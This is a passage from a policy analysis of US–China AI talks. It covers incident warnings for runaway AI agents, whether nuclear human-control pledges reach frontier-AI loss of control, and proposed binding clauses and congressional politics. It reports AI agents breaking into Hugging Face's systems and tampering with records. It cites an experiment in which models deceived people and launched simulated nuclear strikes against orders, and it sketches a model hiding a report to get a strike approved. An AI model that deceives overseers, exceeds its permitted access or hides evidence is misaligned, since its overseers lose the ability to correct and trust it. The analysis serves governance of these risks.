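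How much a warning should change the receiver's mind depends on how often a guilty sender would send it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 30% chance that an intrusion is deliberate. It expects Washington to call the intrusion an accident in 90% of real accidents, and also in 60% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. After the message, Beijing's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack should fall only to 22%.

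Suppose the message also explains how to recognize and block the agent, and the advice works. An attacker would rarely help to end its own operation. If Beijing thinks Washington would send such advice only 5% of the time after launching an attack, its estimate of the chance that the incident was deliberate falls to about 2%. As in Kydd's model of trust, the message is convincing because a hostile government would not want to send it.

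Washington would also be more believable if it sent the warning before Beijing had noticed anything, because a guilty government would usually prefer to stay quiet until caught. This is another argument for early warnings like Triolo's, even when an intrusion has done no damage.

However, a government could exploit the channel. It might disclose a minor operation to protect a bigger one, or blame its spies' work on a company's runaway agent. The other government could ask the company for records, but the agent may have tampered with them, as the agents at Hugging Face did. The excuse would probably become less believable if one side used it often, but a spy agency might still find it useful once or twice.

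### A warning that reveals a weakness

Triolo thinks that a channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A full account of an intrusion by an AI agent would reveal what the agent can do, where its developer's monitoring failed and which flaw let it in. If many other computers have the same flaw, the country receiving the account could use it against them before anyone repaired it.

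American officials would worry about sharing details of security flaws through the channel because a 2021 Chinese rule requires makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. An American government review board said in 2022 that the rule could give the Chinese state early knowledge of unfixed flaws. Chinese officials have a similar reason for caution, since the American government keeps some flaws secret for intelligence work.

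A useful first warning doesn't need most of that information. It could state which system the agent had entered, when it got in, whether it was still running, how to recognize and block it, and whom to call. The sender could leave out how the developer built the model and hold back details of the flaw until the software's maker had repaired it. This would work less well if the receiver could stop the agent only by fixing the flaw. Washington would then have to choose between leaving a Chinese hospital exposed and telling Beijing how to get into similar hospitals elsewhere.

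Some incidents will not fit the channel. Stephen Wu's possible examples of incidents include the theft of a model. If American officials suspected Chinese spies, warning Beijing would mainly reveal how much Washington knew. But both governments would benefit from knowing about the theft if the suspects were a criminal gang that might release the model or use it carelessly.

### An incident that touches nuclear command

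Sisson proposes that both leaders hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command. This would be difficult because officials at an AI office would first have to recognize such an incident.

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a network in western China and slows it down. The company sees only a list of addresses, but the network carries data from early-warning satellites, and a Chinese crew sees part of its screen go blank. An American attack might begin this way, so the crew reports a possible threat. The company may not yet know that anything has happened, and a four-hour reporting deadline would be far too long for a leader who may have to decide how to respond in minutes.

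The Chinese office would have to recognize the address on its own, because Beijing could not give Washington a list of its nuclear networks without also showing American planners what to attack. Someone in the office, or someone it can reach at once, must therefore know which networks are sensitive. The Americans could help by treating any intrusion into a military network, or into a network they cannot identify, as urgent. They would send some unnecessary alerts, but that would be a minor drawback given the stakes.

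The warning would also need to reach the armed forces, but the incident channel is separate from the unsigned military memorandum on crisis communications. Until the two governments connect these arrangements, an engineer in Beijing could receive an accurate American warning that never reaches the officer watching the blank screen.

An agreement could require the office that receives an alert about a military network to pass it to the command center before trying to verify it. Officers at the command center should not treat the alert as proof of an accident, since an attacker might send a false one to delay retaliation. But the alert would give them a reason to check another sensor before telling their leader that an attack had begun.

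## Whether nuclear pledges say anything about losing control of frontier AI

Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding would oblige anyone to warn others about an AI agent that has escaped human control. People who want to start with nuclear weapons can reply that a pledge also matters for the principle behind it. A state that insists on human decisions about nuclear use has accepted that some decisions must never be left to a machine. If it means that, it should be willing to say the same about other machines that could do irreversible harm.

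### The case for a general principle

The argument that nuclear pledges are relevant to losing control of frontier AI is strongest when it starts from the reasons for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody can undo a nuclear attack, and software can fail in ways its designers did not foresee, so a person should be able to assess the situation and refuse to launch. The same reasons apply to an AI system that might escape its operators' control.

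Biden and Xi also made no exception in the Lima sentence for software that makes fewer mistakes than people do. A government that took the sentence seriously would seem to believe that skill alone is not enough reason to let a machine decide. It would then need some other reason to let an AI system decide, for instance, how to build its own successor.

Sullivan called human control over the nuclear decision "a good place to start" and presented it as an example of managing risk "in vital areas", according to Arpu's *AI Out of Nuclear Launch Decisions, Say US and China*. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026, goes further. Its possible bans include AI in nuclear command and control, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* reports. The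 campaign's organizers say Washington and Beijing have already accepted the nuclear ban. But the organizers' version covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launch authority, which is more than the two governments agreed to in Lima.

Fujimoto and Benz call nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. They want arms control to address military AI that only pretends to share its trainers' goals, a problem close to loss of control. But they hope to borrow nuclear policy's experience with verification and confidence-building. They do not argue that a state that promises to keep launch decisions in human hands has accepted anything about other AI.

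To show that a nuclear pledge reflects concern about losing control of frontier AI, one would have to know why the state made it. A ruler might insist on human control so that no machine or ambitious general can start a nuclear war without him. That motive doesn't commit him to anything about a company's AI research. Or he might make the pledge because it requires him to give up nothing. A year before the Lima meeting, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a remark about AI-controlled nuclear weapons: "Even the craziest dictator can probably agree."

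China refused to sign the wider Seoul text two months before Lima (Fortune, 2024), which is moderate evidence that it meant its Lima promise narrowly. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* argues that an agreement on nuclear weapons would be far easier to reach than one on other autonomous weapons. If the principle of human control barely extends from nuclear missiles to armed drones, it probably does not extend to frontier AI laboratories.

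Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* more directly opposes borrowing from arms control. It argues that arms control talks have mostly been about states threatening other states, while AI risk also comes from misaligned systems and from people outside government.

### Four differences

A nuclear pledge governs a decision made at an identifiable moment, so one can ask who made it. Loss of control, by contrast, is about how a system behaves. An AI agent working on a long task may take thousands of small steps, and the harmful one may look like all the others. If an agent takes 5,000 steps in an afternoon and a person spends twenty seconds approving each, the approvals take almost 28 hours, which makes the agent too slow to be useful.

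A developer could instead require human approval for a few kinds of action, such as sending data outside the company or starting a new training run. This resembles the nuclear pledge and is probably the most useful thing to borrow from it. But it works only if something physically stops the agent from acting without approval, as a coded lock prevents unauthorized use of a warhead. An instruction to ask first is much weaker, since the agent may ignore it.

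The pledge also binds governments, while companies build frontier AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite Kissinger and Allison, who put this first among the reasons that nuclear arms control is an imperfect model for AI. Asialink adds that many companies compete in the United States, so more people have to take part in the talks. This is a serious practical problem, but it does not refute the argument from principle, because governments already regulate private companies. The oil tanker rules that Downs and colleagues describe worked because ports could turn away privately owned ships.

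A harder problem is that the Lima statement rules out deliberately delegating the launch decision, while loss of control is unintended. A president can keep a promise not to hand that decision to a computer simply by not doing it, but can't guarantee in the same way that an accident won't happen. A joint statement that neither country will lose control of its AI would therefore mean less than the Lima statement, because both governments could believe they were keeping it until one of them lost control.

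To address accidents, governments have to promise precautions, so the better nuclear precedent is the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, in which Washington and Moscow each agreed to keep improving its safeguards and to report certain unexplained events. Delegation still matters, because a company that chooses to let AI run its research with little supervision makes an accident more likely. A rule about that choice could look much like a nuclear pledge.

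A state keeps the nuclear pledge by having a human decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but a capable AI system may mislead or ignore that human. Fujimoto and Benz summarize an experiment in which Xu and colleagues tested twelve language models in simulated settings. The models sometimes deceived people without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

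Disobedience and deception by a model call for different remedies. If a model launches a weapon after a commander has said no, the state has broken the Lima pledge because it gave the model the means to launch. The state could have prevented this by not connecting the model to the weapon. But if the model hides evidence that would have made the commander say no, the state has still kept the pledge, because the commander gave the order.

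Giving one reviewer independent information can protect against deception better than adding more reviewers, which would not help much. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer stops 90% of the dangerous actions she can see, but the model hides 80% of them from her. She stops 18% of the total. A second, equally good reviewer looking at the same screen would raise this to about 20%. A separate record that cut the hidden share to 40% would let one reviewer stop 54%.

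This last difference also weakens the nuclear pledge. If armed forces start using frontier models to prepare nuclear decisions, a promise that a person will decide is useful only if the model is not misleading that person. So although nuclear pledges do little to keep frontier AI under control, progress on controlling it could make those pledges more meaningful.

### The pledges applied to five cases

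If an AI early-warning system reports missiles that do not exist and a leader retaliates, the state has still kept the Lima pledge, because a person decided to launch. It has also kept the Shenzhen understanding under the narrower wordings, because a human was involved in the launch. Bessent's widest wording, "any military decisions that SI makes" in The Straits Times, might also require an officer to take part in the software's judgment that missiles are coming, since that judgment could be called a military decision.

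In 1983, Stanislav Petrov concluded that a Soviet warning of incoming US missiles was a false alarm. Brookings attributes his conclusion more to instinct than to formal procedure, and says no one knows whether an AI system would have reached it. Such a false alarm is an error rather than a loss of control, provided the operators can still correct or switch off the software.

If a company's agent breaks into another organization's systems without being asked, as happened at Hugging Face, neither text applies, because nobody has made a decision about nuclear weapons or a military operation. If an army's agent did this, Bessent's widest wording might apply, but the army could say it had made no decision. Such a break-in is loss of control if the operators cannot reliably stop the agent.

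**AI that runs AI research.** Suppose a company lets an AI system choose experiments, write the code and train the next model, while a few employees read weekly summaries. Neither text applies here either, although this case is the best test of the supposed general rule against handing such decisions to AI. If Biden and Xi had accepted that rule, we would expect it to apply here, because the delegation is deliberate, the consequences could be hard to reverse, and the company could have kept people in charge. The arrangement gives employees fewer chances to notice that something is going wrong, though it is not itself loss of control.

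**A model that persuades an officer.** Suppose a model advising a headquarters was rewarded in training for getting its plans accepted. To get a strike approved, it leaves out a report that the target has moved next to a hospital, and an officer approves the strike. The Lima pledge does not apply if the strike is conventional. If the strike were nuclear and the officer had authority to order it, the state would have formally kept the pledge. It would also have kept the Shenzhen understanding, since a human was involved.

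Human advisers also persuade officers, so persuasion alone does not show that a model has taken control. A fair test is whether the officer would have approved the strike with the same information as the model. If not, the model has effectively controlled the outcome. This goes beyond automation bias, because a capable model could learn which arguments work even on officers trained to doubt a machine's advice.

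**An agent in a nuclear network.** If a company's agent strayed into a network that carries missile-warning data, the Lima pledge would remain intact unless the agent could launch a weapon. Shanahan explains that American doctrine separates nuclear command and control, meaning the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from the larger system that includes communications. The pledge covers a decision within command and control, but the agent would have entered the larger system.

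Read more generously, Lima implies a duty to secure the launch system. The leaders affirmed the need to "maintain" human control, and a state could hardly maintain control of its launch decisions if it left that system open to outside software. But the duty would fall on the state that owns the system, not on the country whose company released the agent. The Shenzhen understanding does not apply, because the agent was not making a military decision for anyone.

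| Case | Lima statement | Shenzhen understanding | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, then a leader retaliates | Kept | Kept, except perhaps on the widest wording | No |
| Company's agent enters outside computers | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, if operators cannot reliably stop it |
| AI runs AI research with little supervision | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not yet, but more likely |
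| Model misleads an officer into approving a strike | Kept in form if the strike is nuclear | Kept in form | Yes, if nobody can detect and correct it |
| Company's agent strays into a nuclear network | Kept unless it can launch a weapon | Does not apply | Yes, if operators cannot reliably stop it |

On an ordinary reading, neither text clearly forbids any of the five. The pledges were not written for most of these cases, so a government can keep both while its companies lose control of their systems.

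### What "under human control" means

Throughout the second half of 2026, Chinese officials used the phrase "under human control" to refer to control of AI itself. The earlier Lima pledge was about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the similar wording makes the two sound linked.

The fullest Chinese explanation is Sun (2026), *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the foreign ministry, attributed to Xi the demand that AI be "always under human control" and put it under the heading of making AI "secure and controllable". His one concrete worry was that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and he called for preventing "abuses and malicious use". He also mentioned "inherent" risks of AI, which could include a system acting by itself, but he did not mention nuclear weapons.

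In September, the phrase "human control" again appeared beside misuse. According to the Chinese readout that Stan quotes, Xi said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and the next sentence was "AI must be kept under human control." People can misuse AI without losing control of it, so either the two sentences address different dangers or "human control" means control by the right humans.

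In Shenzhen in November, Xi linked human control to preventing AI's *anquan* risks, using a Chinese word that covers both safety and security. Xinhua's Chinese text puts this statement right after a passage on drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. It names four Chinese officials who attended, none from the armed forces. This makes it less likely that Xi was describing a military agreement, though the list is incomplete and leaders can discuss weapons without military officials present.

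American officials have used similar language for both subjects. According to ChinaTechNews, Bessent spoke on 10 November of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" in the same sentence as testing advanced models before release. Ten days later he said that humans should be involved in military decisions. The first remark was about frontier AI and the second about weapons, but someone who heard both might take them for one policy.

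Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits on superintelligence. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*.

"Losing control" can also have an even broader meaning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to the VOA article that also reported Bessent's account of Shenzhen. Wang was worried about a "handover" of society to AI. That could happen even if humans still made every nuclear launch decision and no system disobeyed an order, because people could gradually let machines run everything else.

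The phrase obscures the difference between the two subjects more than it connects them. It has some diplomatic value, because Beijing can use it to support either set of talks without choosing between them, and officials could later cite it when proposing a specific rule. But two governments can repeat it for years without noticing that they disagree about what needs controlling.

According to Fudan University, the *Wall Street Journal* reported before the May summit in Beijing that the AI agenda under consideration had narrowed to three risks, including unexpected failures or loss of control. This suggests that officials can take up loss of control by name rather than through a nuclear pledge, though it does not show that the leaders discussed it. People drafting prohibitions also tend to treat the subjects separately. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026)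 covers loss of control in one chapter and autonomous weapons and military escalation in another.

### Clauses that would reach frontier AI

A pledge of human control could have real content for frontier AI if the two governments added clauses such as these:

- Each government will make the rules below binding on developers in its country.
- A named employee must approve every training run for a frontier model, after seeing what work AI systems did to prepare it, and must be able to stop the run.
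- Developers must block their agents from entering outside computers without permission, using barriers the agents cannot change.
- Developers must regularly test whether they can shut down their most capable models, including models they use only internally, and report failures to their government.
- Anyone who approves a decision reserved for people must have some relevant information that no AI system selected or could have altered.
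- Neither state will connect a general-purpose AI agent to a network that can carry a nuclear launch order.

The rule on training runs is modeled most directly on the nuclear pledge, since it requires a person to make a decision. It would cover AI running AI research. It also has the pledge's weakness, because an employee could approve everything without reading it. A foreign inspector could check that the approvals exist, but would have a much harder time checking whether anyone had thought about them.

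The requirements for barriers and shutdown tests draw more on the 1971 accidents agreement. They are precautions against something nobody intends, and each would apply to an agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Inspectors could examine a barrier or watch a test, but they could not be sure that the model would behave the same way when nobody was testing it. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for reading a model's internal workings cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

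Campaigners have suggested stronger wording, quoted in Briefly, that would ban the development of AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Negotiators would have to clarify whether the ban applies to any self-improving system that a developer builds without permission, or only to a system that could improve itself without authorization. A company could satisfy the first version by getting approval before it started development. To satisfy the second, it would need to show that the system could not improve itself without authorization, which is much more demanding and closer to what people fear about loss of control.

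Another proposed ban would cover systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose "meaningful human control". It would apply to frontier AI whatever its purpose, but how much it restricts would depend on how the ability to shut a system down is tested. Although a company can always turn off its own computers, it may be unable to turn off a copy of the model that has reached someone else's, so the clause should require developers to show that they can prevent such copies.

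For nuclear networks, the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) includes a prohibition on offensive AI capacities. If the two governments applied such a ban to AI attacks on each other's nuclear command systems, it would protect warning centers from deliberate interference. They would still need the rule on barriers for the stray agent, because the company in that case never meant its agent to go near a warning network.

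## Support and suspicion in Washington

Rules like these would need support in Washington, where nuclear weapons look like the easier subject. Members of both parties have backed bills that would ban AI from launching them, and members of both parties worry about helping China catch up in frontier AI. But the bills are weaker evidence of support for nuclear talks than they seem, because they restrict only American forces. A senator can vote for one without trusting China or wanting to talk to it.

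### Nuclear launch in bills and laws

In spring 2023 Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or choose targets for a nuclear launch. A person would have had to control which target was attacked, and when, where and how.

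LegiScan, a service that tracks bills, lists 21 Democrats and five Republicans as sponsors in the House. The Republicans were Ken Buck, Juan Ciscomani, Marcus Molinaro, Alexander Mooney and Zachary Nunn. In the Senate, it lists Markey, Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and the independent Bernie Sanders, but no Republicans. Neither version got out of committee.

Lieu tried again that summer with an amendment to the defense authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Ciscomani and Nunn supported him again, according to *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* (Kasperowicz, 2023). His first version defined human control much as the bill had. His revised version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), dropped the definition and kept only a sentence directing the defense secretary to ensure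 that any nuclear launch requires meaningful human control.

Congress first set a policy on the subject in law in December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting, in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. The advocacy group Encode, which helped draft the section, calls it the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. It was the first in legislation, but the Biden administration had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved.

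Section 1638 is a statement of policy rather than a ban. Its text, reproduced in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* from the AI law database AGORA, says that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. It forbids no spending and sets no penalty. It also supports using AI in early-warning networks and military planning. AGORA's summary overstates the section by describing it as a requirement.

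The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, according to Goss in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. It has nearly two dozen AI provisions, but apparently no rule on nuclear launch. Neither the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nor the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists one, though both cover only selected provisions.

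The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft for fiscal 2027 would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The ban would cover automatic retaliation, which the Lima statement does not clearly rule out.

Most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons and AI came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who had proposed her own limits, told NOTUS that inclusion in the base text meant there was bipartisan agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

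The draft also includes much of two bills that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced that month:

- The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require that commanders and operators can understand, supervise and stop an autonomous weapon's use of force. It would also create a Pentagon database of failures and near misses, modeled on reporting in aviation.
- The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act would have the Pentagon study whether troops lose skills as they rely on AI.

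The announcement from Senator Mark Kelly's office, *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, calls both bills bipartisan but names a Republican partner, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, only for the study of skills. It does not mention nuclear weapons. Frudd reports that neither bill had passed on its own by late November.

| Text | What it covers | Legal force | Status in late November 2026 |
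|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | Nuclear launch and targeting | Would have bound the government | Died in committee |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | Nuclear safeguards and the president's decisions | Statement of policy | Law |
| Kelly's two bills, June 2026 | Use of force in general, and troops' skills | Would bind the Pentagon | Partly included in the Senate draft |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Would bind the Pentagon | Approved in committee, stuck on the floor |

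### Votes that were about something else

The vote counts on the fiscal 2027 bills don't measure support for a launch ban. The Senate committee approved its draft 18 to 9, and all nine opponents were Democrats (Office of the Senate Republican Leader, 2026), even though Democrats had written most of the bill's AI rules.

On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Democrats blocked it in protest at the war with Iran.

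The House committee had approved its own version by 44 to 12, Roll Call reported in *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*. But on 22 July the full House passed it by only 216 to 212. Six Democrats voted for it and 205 against, according to MS Now's *Democrats turn annual defense bill into a vote on Trump’s Iran war* (2026). The House text also leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its directive on autonomous weapons, while the Senate draft would write many of the rules into law.

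It is uncertain whether the launch ban will survive. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the outgoing Congress had little time to agree on a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, told reporters that he expects Congress to settle the bill together with defense spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). A spending dispute could therefore delay the ban, even though few people oppose it.

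### Whether the rule is popular because it is cheap

The sponsors of the 2023 bill presented it partly as a restatement of what the government already did. In their findings, they quoted the Biden administration's 2022 promise and a national commission on AI, which had urged Washington to affirm "existing U.S. policy" on human authorization and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Strategic Command also plans to keep a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

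If rules on nuclear AI win support because they demand little of the Pentagon, that support should shrink when a rule would restrict something the Pentagon wants. This seems to happen. On 2 June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed barring AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as launching them (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). Eight days later the Senate committee finished a draft that banned AI from launch decisions but not from targeting. The committee may have had too little time to consider her wording, but section 1638 fits the pattern too, because it protects the president's decision and encourages the use of AI in warning and planning.

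A rule that changes nothing may have few opponents, but Congress still failed to pass a binding ban in 2023. Busy legislators have little reason to fight for such a rule. Members had proposed more than 1,300 amendments to that year's defense bill, according to Kasperowicz. The Pentagon may also prefer a policy it can revise to a binding law.

By 2026 a binding rule would have required the administration to give up more. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of it. In a strategy memo the same day, he argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Pentagon then retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to remove limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In June Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's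 directive on autonomous weapons.

Hegseth clearly wanted freedom to decide how the armed forces use AI, though there is no sign that he wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons. Republican senators still accepted a limit on that freedom, which is better evidence of real support than the five Republican sponsors in 2023.

### A rule for Americans and talks with China

Some members of Congress want nuclear talks with China. Resolutions in both chambers call for dialogue with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear risks and arms control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The report accompanying the Senate's draft defense bill directs Pentagon officials to brief Congress on possible measures to reduce nuclear and space risks among the United States, Russia and China. But the resolutions would not oblige the administration to negotiate, and a briefing may not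 lead to an agreement.

Congress has also restricted what American officers can discuss. The defense act for fiscal 2000 bars the Pentagon from exchanges with China's armed forces that would create a security risk by exposing advanced American capabilities, including nuclear operations. The law could hinder detailed talks about how each side's warning software works, though a president could still repeat the human-control pledge.

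Skeptics can also point to China's submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. Beijing reportedly gave Washington little notice, even though the two governments had previously discussed regular launch notifications. A senator who supports the launch ban could therefore still doubt that China would share information about its warning centers.

The contrast between popular nuclear rules and distrusted frontier AI talks is partly misleading, because it compares domestic rules with talks with China. A ban on AI launching American weapons should be compared with a domestic rule for frontier developers, and talks about frontier AI with talks about nuclear systems. Nuclear AI loses much of its advantage in political support as soon as the talks go beyond a general pledge.

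### Fear of losing the lead

Trump objects to cooperating on frontier AI because he thinks the country in the lead has more to lose. According to CBS News, he said in September that the United States was a year or more ahead of China and argued, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is a reasonable argument against sharing training methods but a poor one against sharing accident warnings.

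An American lead in AI even gives Washington a reason to want the incident channel. If American systems are a year ahead, an American AI agent is more likely than a Chinese one to be the first to break into the other country's networks in some new way. Washington would then need to convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident.

In Congress, concern about falling behind comes from both parties:

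- Cotton, the Republican who joined Kelly's bill on skills, said that America's military advantage would depend on "leveraging AI as much as possible".
- Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 to request a briefing on the Pentagon's planned steering committee for advanced AI, and suggested topics related to competition with China.
- Warren, who sponsored the 2023 nuclear bill, joined Banks in 2025 in supporting a bill to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

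Warren's positions are consistent. A person can want humans to control nuclear weapons everywhere and also want China to have fewer AI chips.

The steering committee that Banks asked about is meant to address both concerns. Basumallik and colleagues explain that Congress told it to prepare a policy for managing the risks of the Pentagon's own most advanced AI, and to assess what rivals are building and how to counter it. The legal deadline for setting up the committee was 1 April, but by the end of June there was no public sign that the Pentagon had done so.

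### Chips and copied models

Advanced chips are the main AI technology Washington withholds from China, because developers need large numbers of them to train and run frontier models. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again on 16 November 2026, The Straits Times reported. The new measures also cover data centers outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The most advanced chip Chinese companies could still buy with a license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said they had ordered few.

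These controls could obstruct talks if Beijing demanded looser restrictions in exchange for safety commitments, or if members of Congress feared that Trump would loosen them. Bessent avoided the problem in September by leaving chips out of his proposal for the incident channel. In November, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen even though the new restrictions had come three days earlier. The chip dispute does not make talks impossible, then, though it could have contributed to the uncertainty about the next working session.

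American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. A developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. That April, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, led by Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had used the technique. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

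The companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't easily check their records. But the accusations matter politically even if exaggerated, because officials who believe them will expect Chinese partners to take whatever they can.

The copying is a better reason to limit what talks cover than to refuse them. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, which Chinese developers can apparently get without talks. A copied model may also have the original's abilities without its safeguards. If so, Americans have more reason to want Chinese developers to test their models carefully, and a shared testing method could help them do so.

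Congress has distinguished between using Chinese models and examining them. The fiscal 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, but it lets the defense secretary grant exceptions for research and evaluation.

### Why a Republican administration talked anyway

Trump agreed to the frontier dialogue but refused to slow down or share technology. Bessent explained this after Shenzhen by treating competition and rules as separate matters. According to Frudd, Bessent wanted American laboratories to stay ahead because they provide the best defense against Chinese models. But he thought a promise to involve humans in launching major military operations had "nothing to do with competition."

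Bessent was wrong to claim, as part of his explanation, that "any SI-based attack" comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only months earlier. If he meant only deliberate attacks, he left out the accidents that his proposed incident channel was meant to handle.

The suspicion has therefore persisted, but it has limited what the talks cover and has not prevented them. The administration will discuss incidents and testing but resists shared technology, chip concessions and global governance. In his November remarks to Fox News, Trump also ruled out regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value." That could exclude any rule that seriously delays a major American company.

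Republican views of the dialogue in Congress are less clear. According to War on the Rocks, many Republicans avoid opposing Trump on defense because they fear losing a primary. Their silence may therefore be deference to him, and they might oppose the same proposal from a Democratic president.

Congress also had few formal occasions to respond. It adjourned at the end of September, within days of Xi's visit, and had urgent decisions to make on military spending when it returned after the elections. Neither summit produced a treaty for the Senate to approve.

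Some Democrats and their allies want more than the summits offered, such as Ansari, who called for a pause. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the September bill to ban superintelligence, had both sponsored the nuclear launch bill in 2023. This doesn't show that supporting a nuclear rule led them to demand much stricter limits on frontier AI, since both already favored more regulation.

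Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 could help the launch ban, and perhaps a federal duty to report AI incidents, but it would not guarantee that the administration complied. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has disputed Congress's authority to limit its power and has refused to follow some congressional directions.

### Public opinion and the laboratories

Most Americans appear to want both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries in AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition, 80% wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% wanted both.

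These answers do not show how many Americans would support an agreement with China. Someone might accept slower development at home if China slowed too, or refuse to rely on any Chinese promise. The survey also came before the incidents and summits of 2026.

Supporters of frontier talks reply to skeptics that even modest talks can be useful. The experts who spoke to VOA thought that an exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would be a reasonable start, though they did not expect technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. That is possible, but the Cold War record is a reason not to count on it.

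Some American AI companies want more than an exchange of information. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed global cooperation, among other steps, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace their work. These companies have good reason to want governments involved, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, and if every American company slows down, Chinese companies may catch up.

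Anthropic's accusations of copying are compatible with its call for cooperation, since a company can try to keep its model away from Chinese competitors and still want them to follow the same safety rules. But the laboratories also benefit if a slowdown preserves their lead, so officials in both capitals have reason to examine the laboratories' proposals in detail.

American companies would also have trouble arranging a slowdown by themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. They would probably need Washington's approval before anyone asked Beijing to join. Trump has agreed to talk with China about accidents, but not to slow American companies down.

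## What Beijing wants from each kind of talks

Beijing has been more willing to discuss frontier AI than nuclear weapons, because American officials who raise nuclear weapons usually want to know how many China has and what it plans to do with them. The Lima statement did not require China to disclose either. Nuclear weapons look like the easier subject to Washington, at least until talks go into detail. On frontier AI, China wants a central role for the United Nations, wider access to the technology and an end to American chip controls, but in September 2026 it agreed to a dialogue that promised none of these.

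### The smaller arsenal

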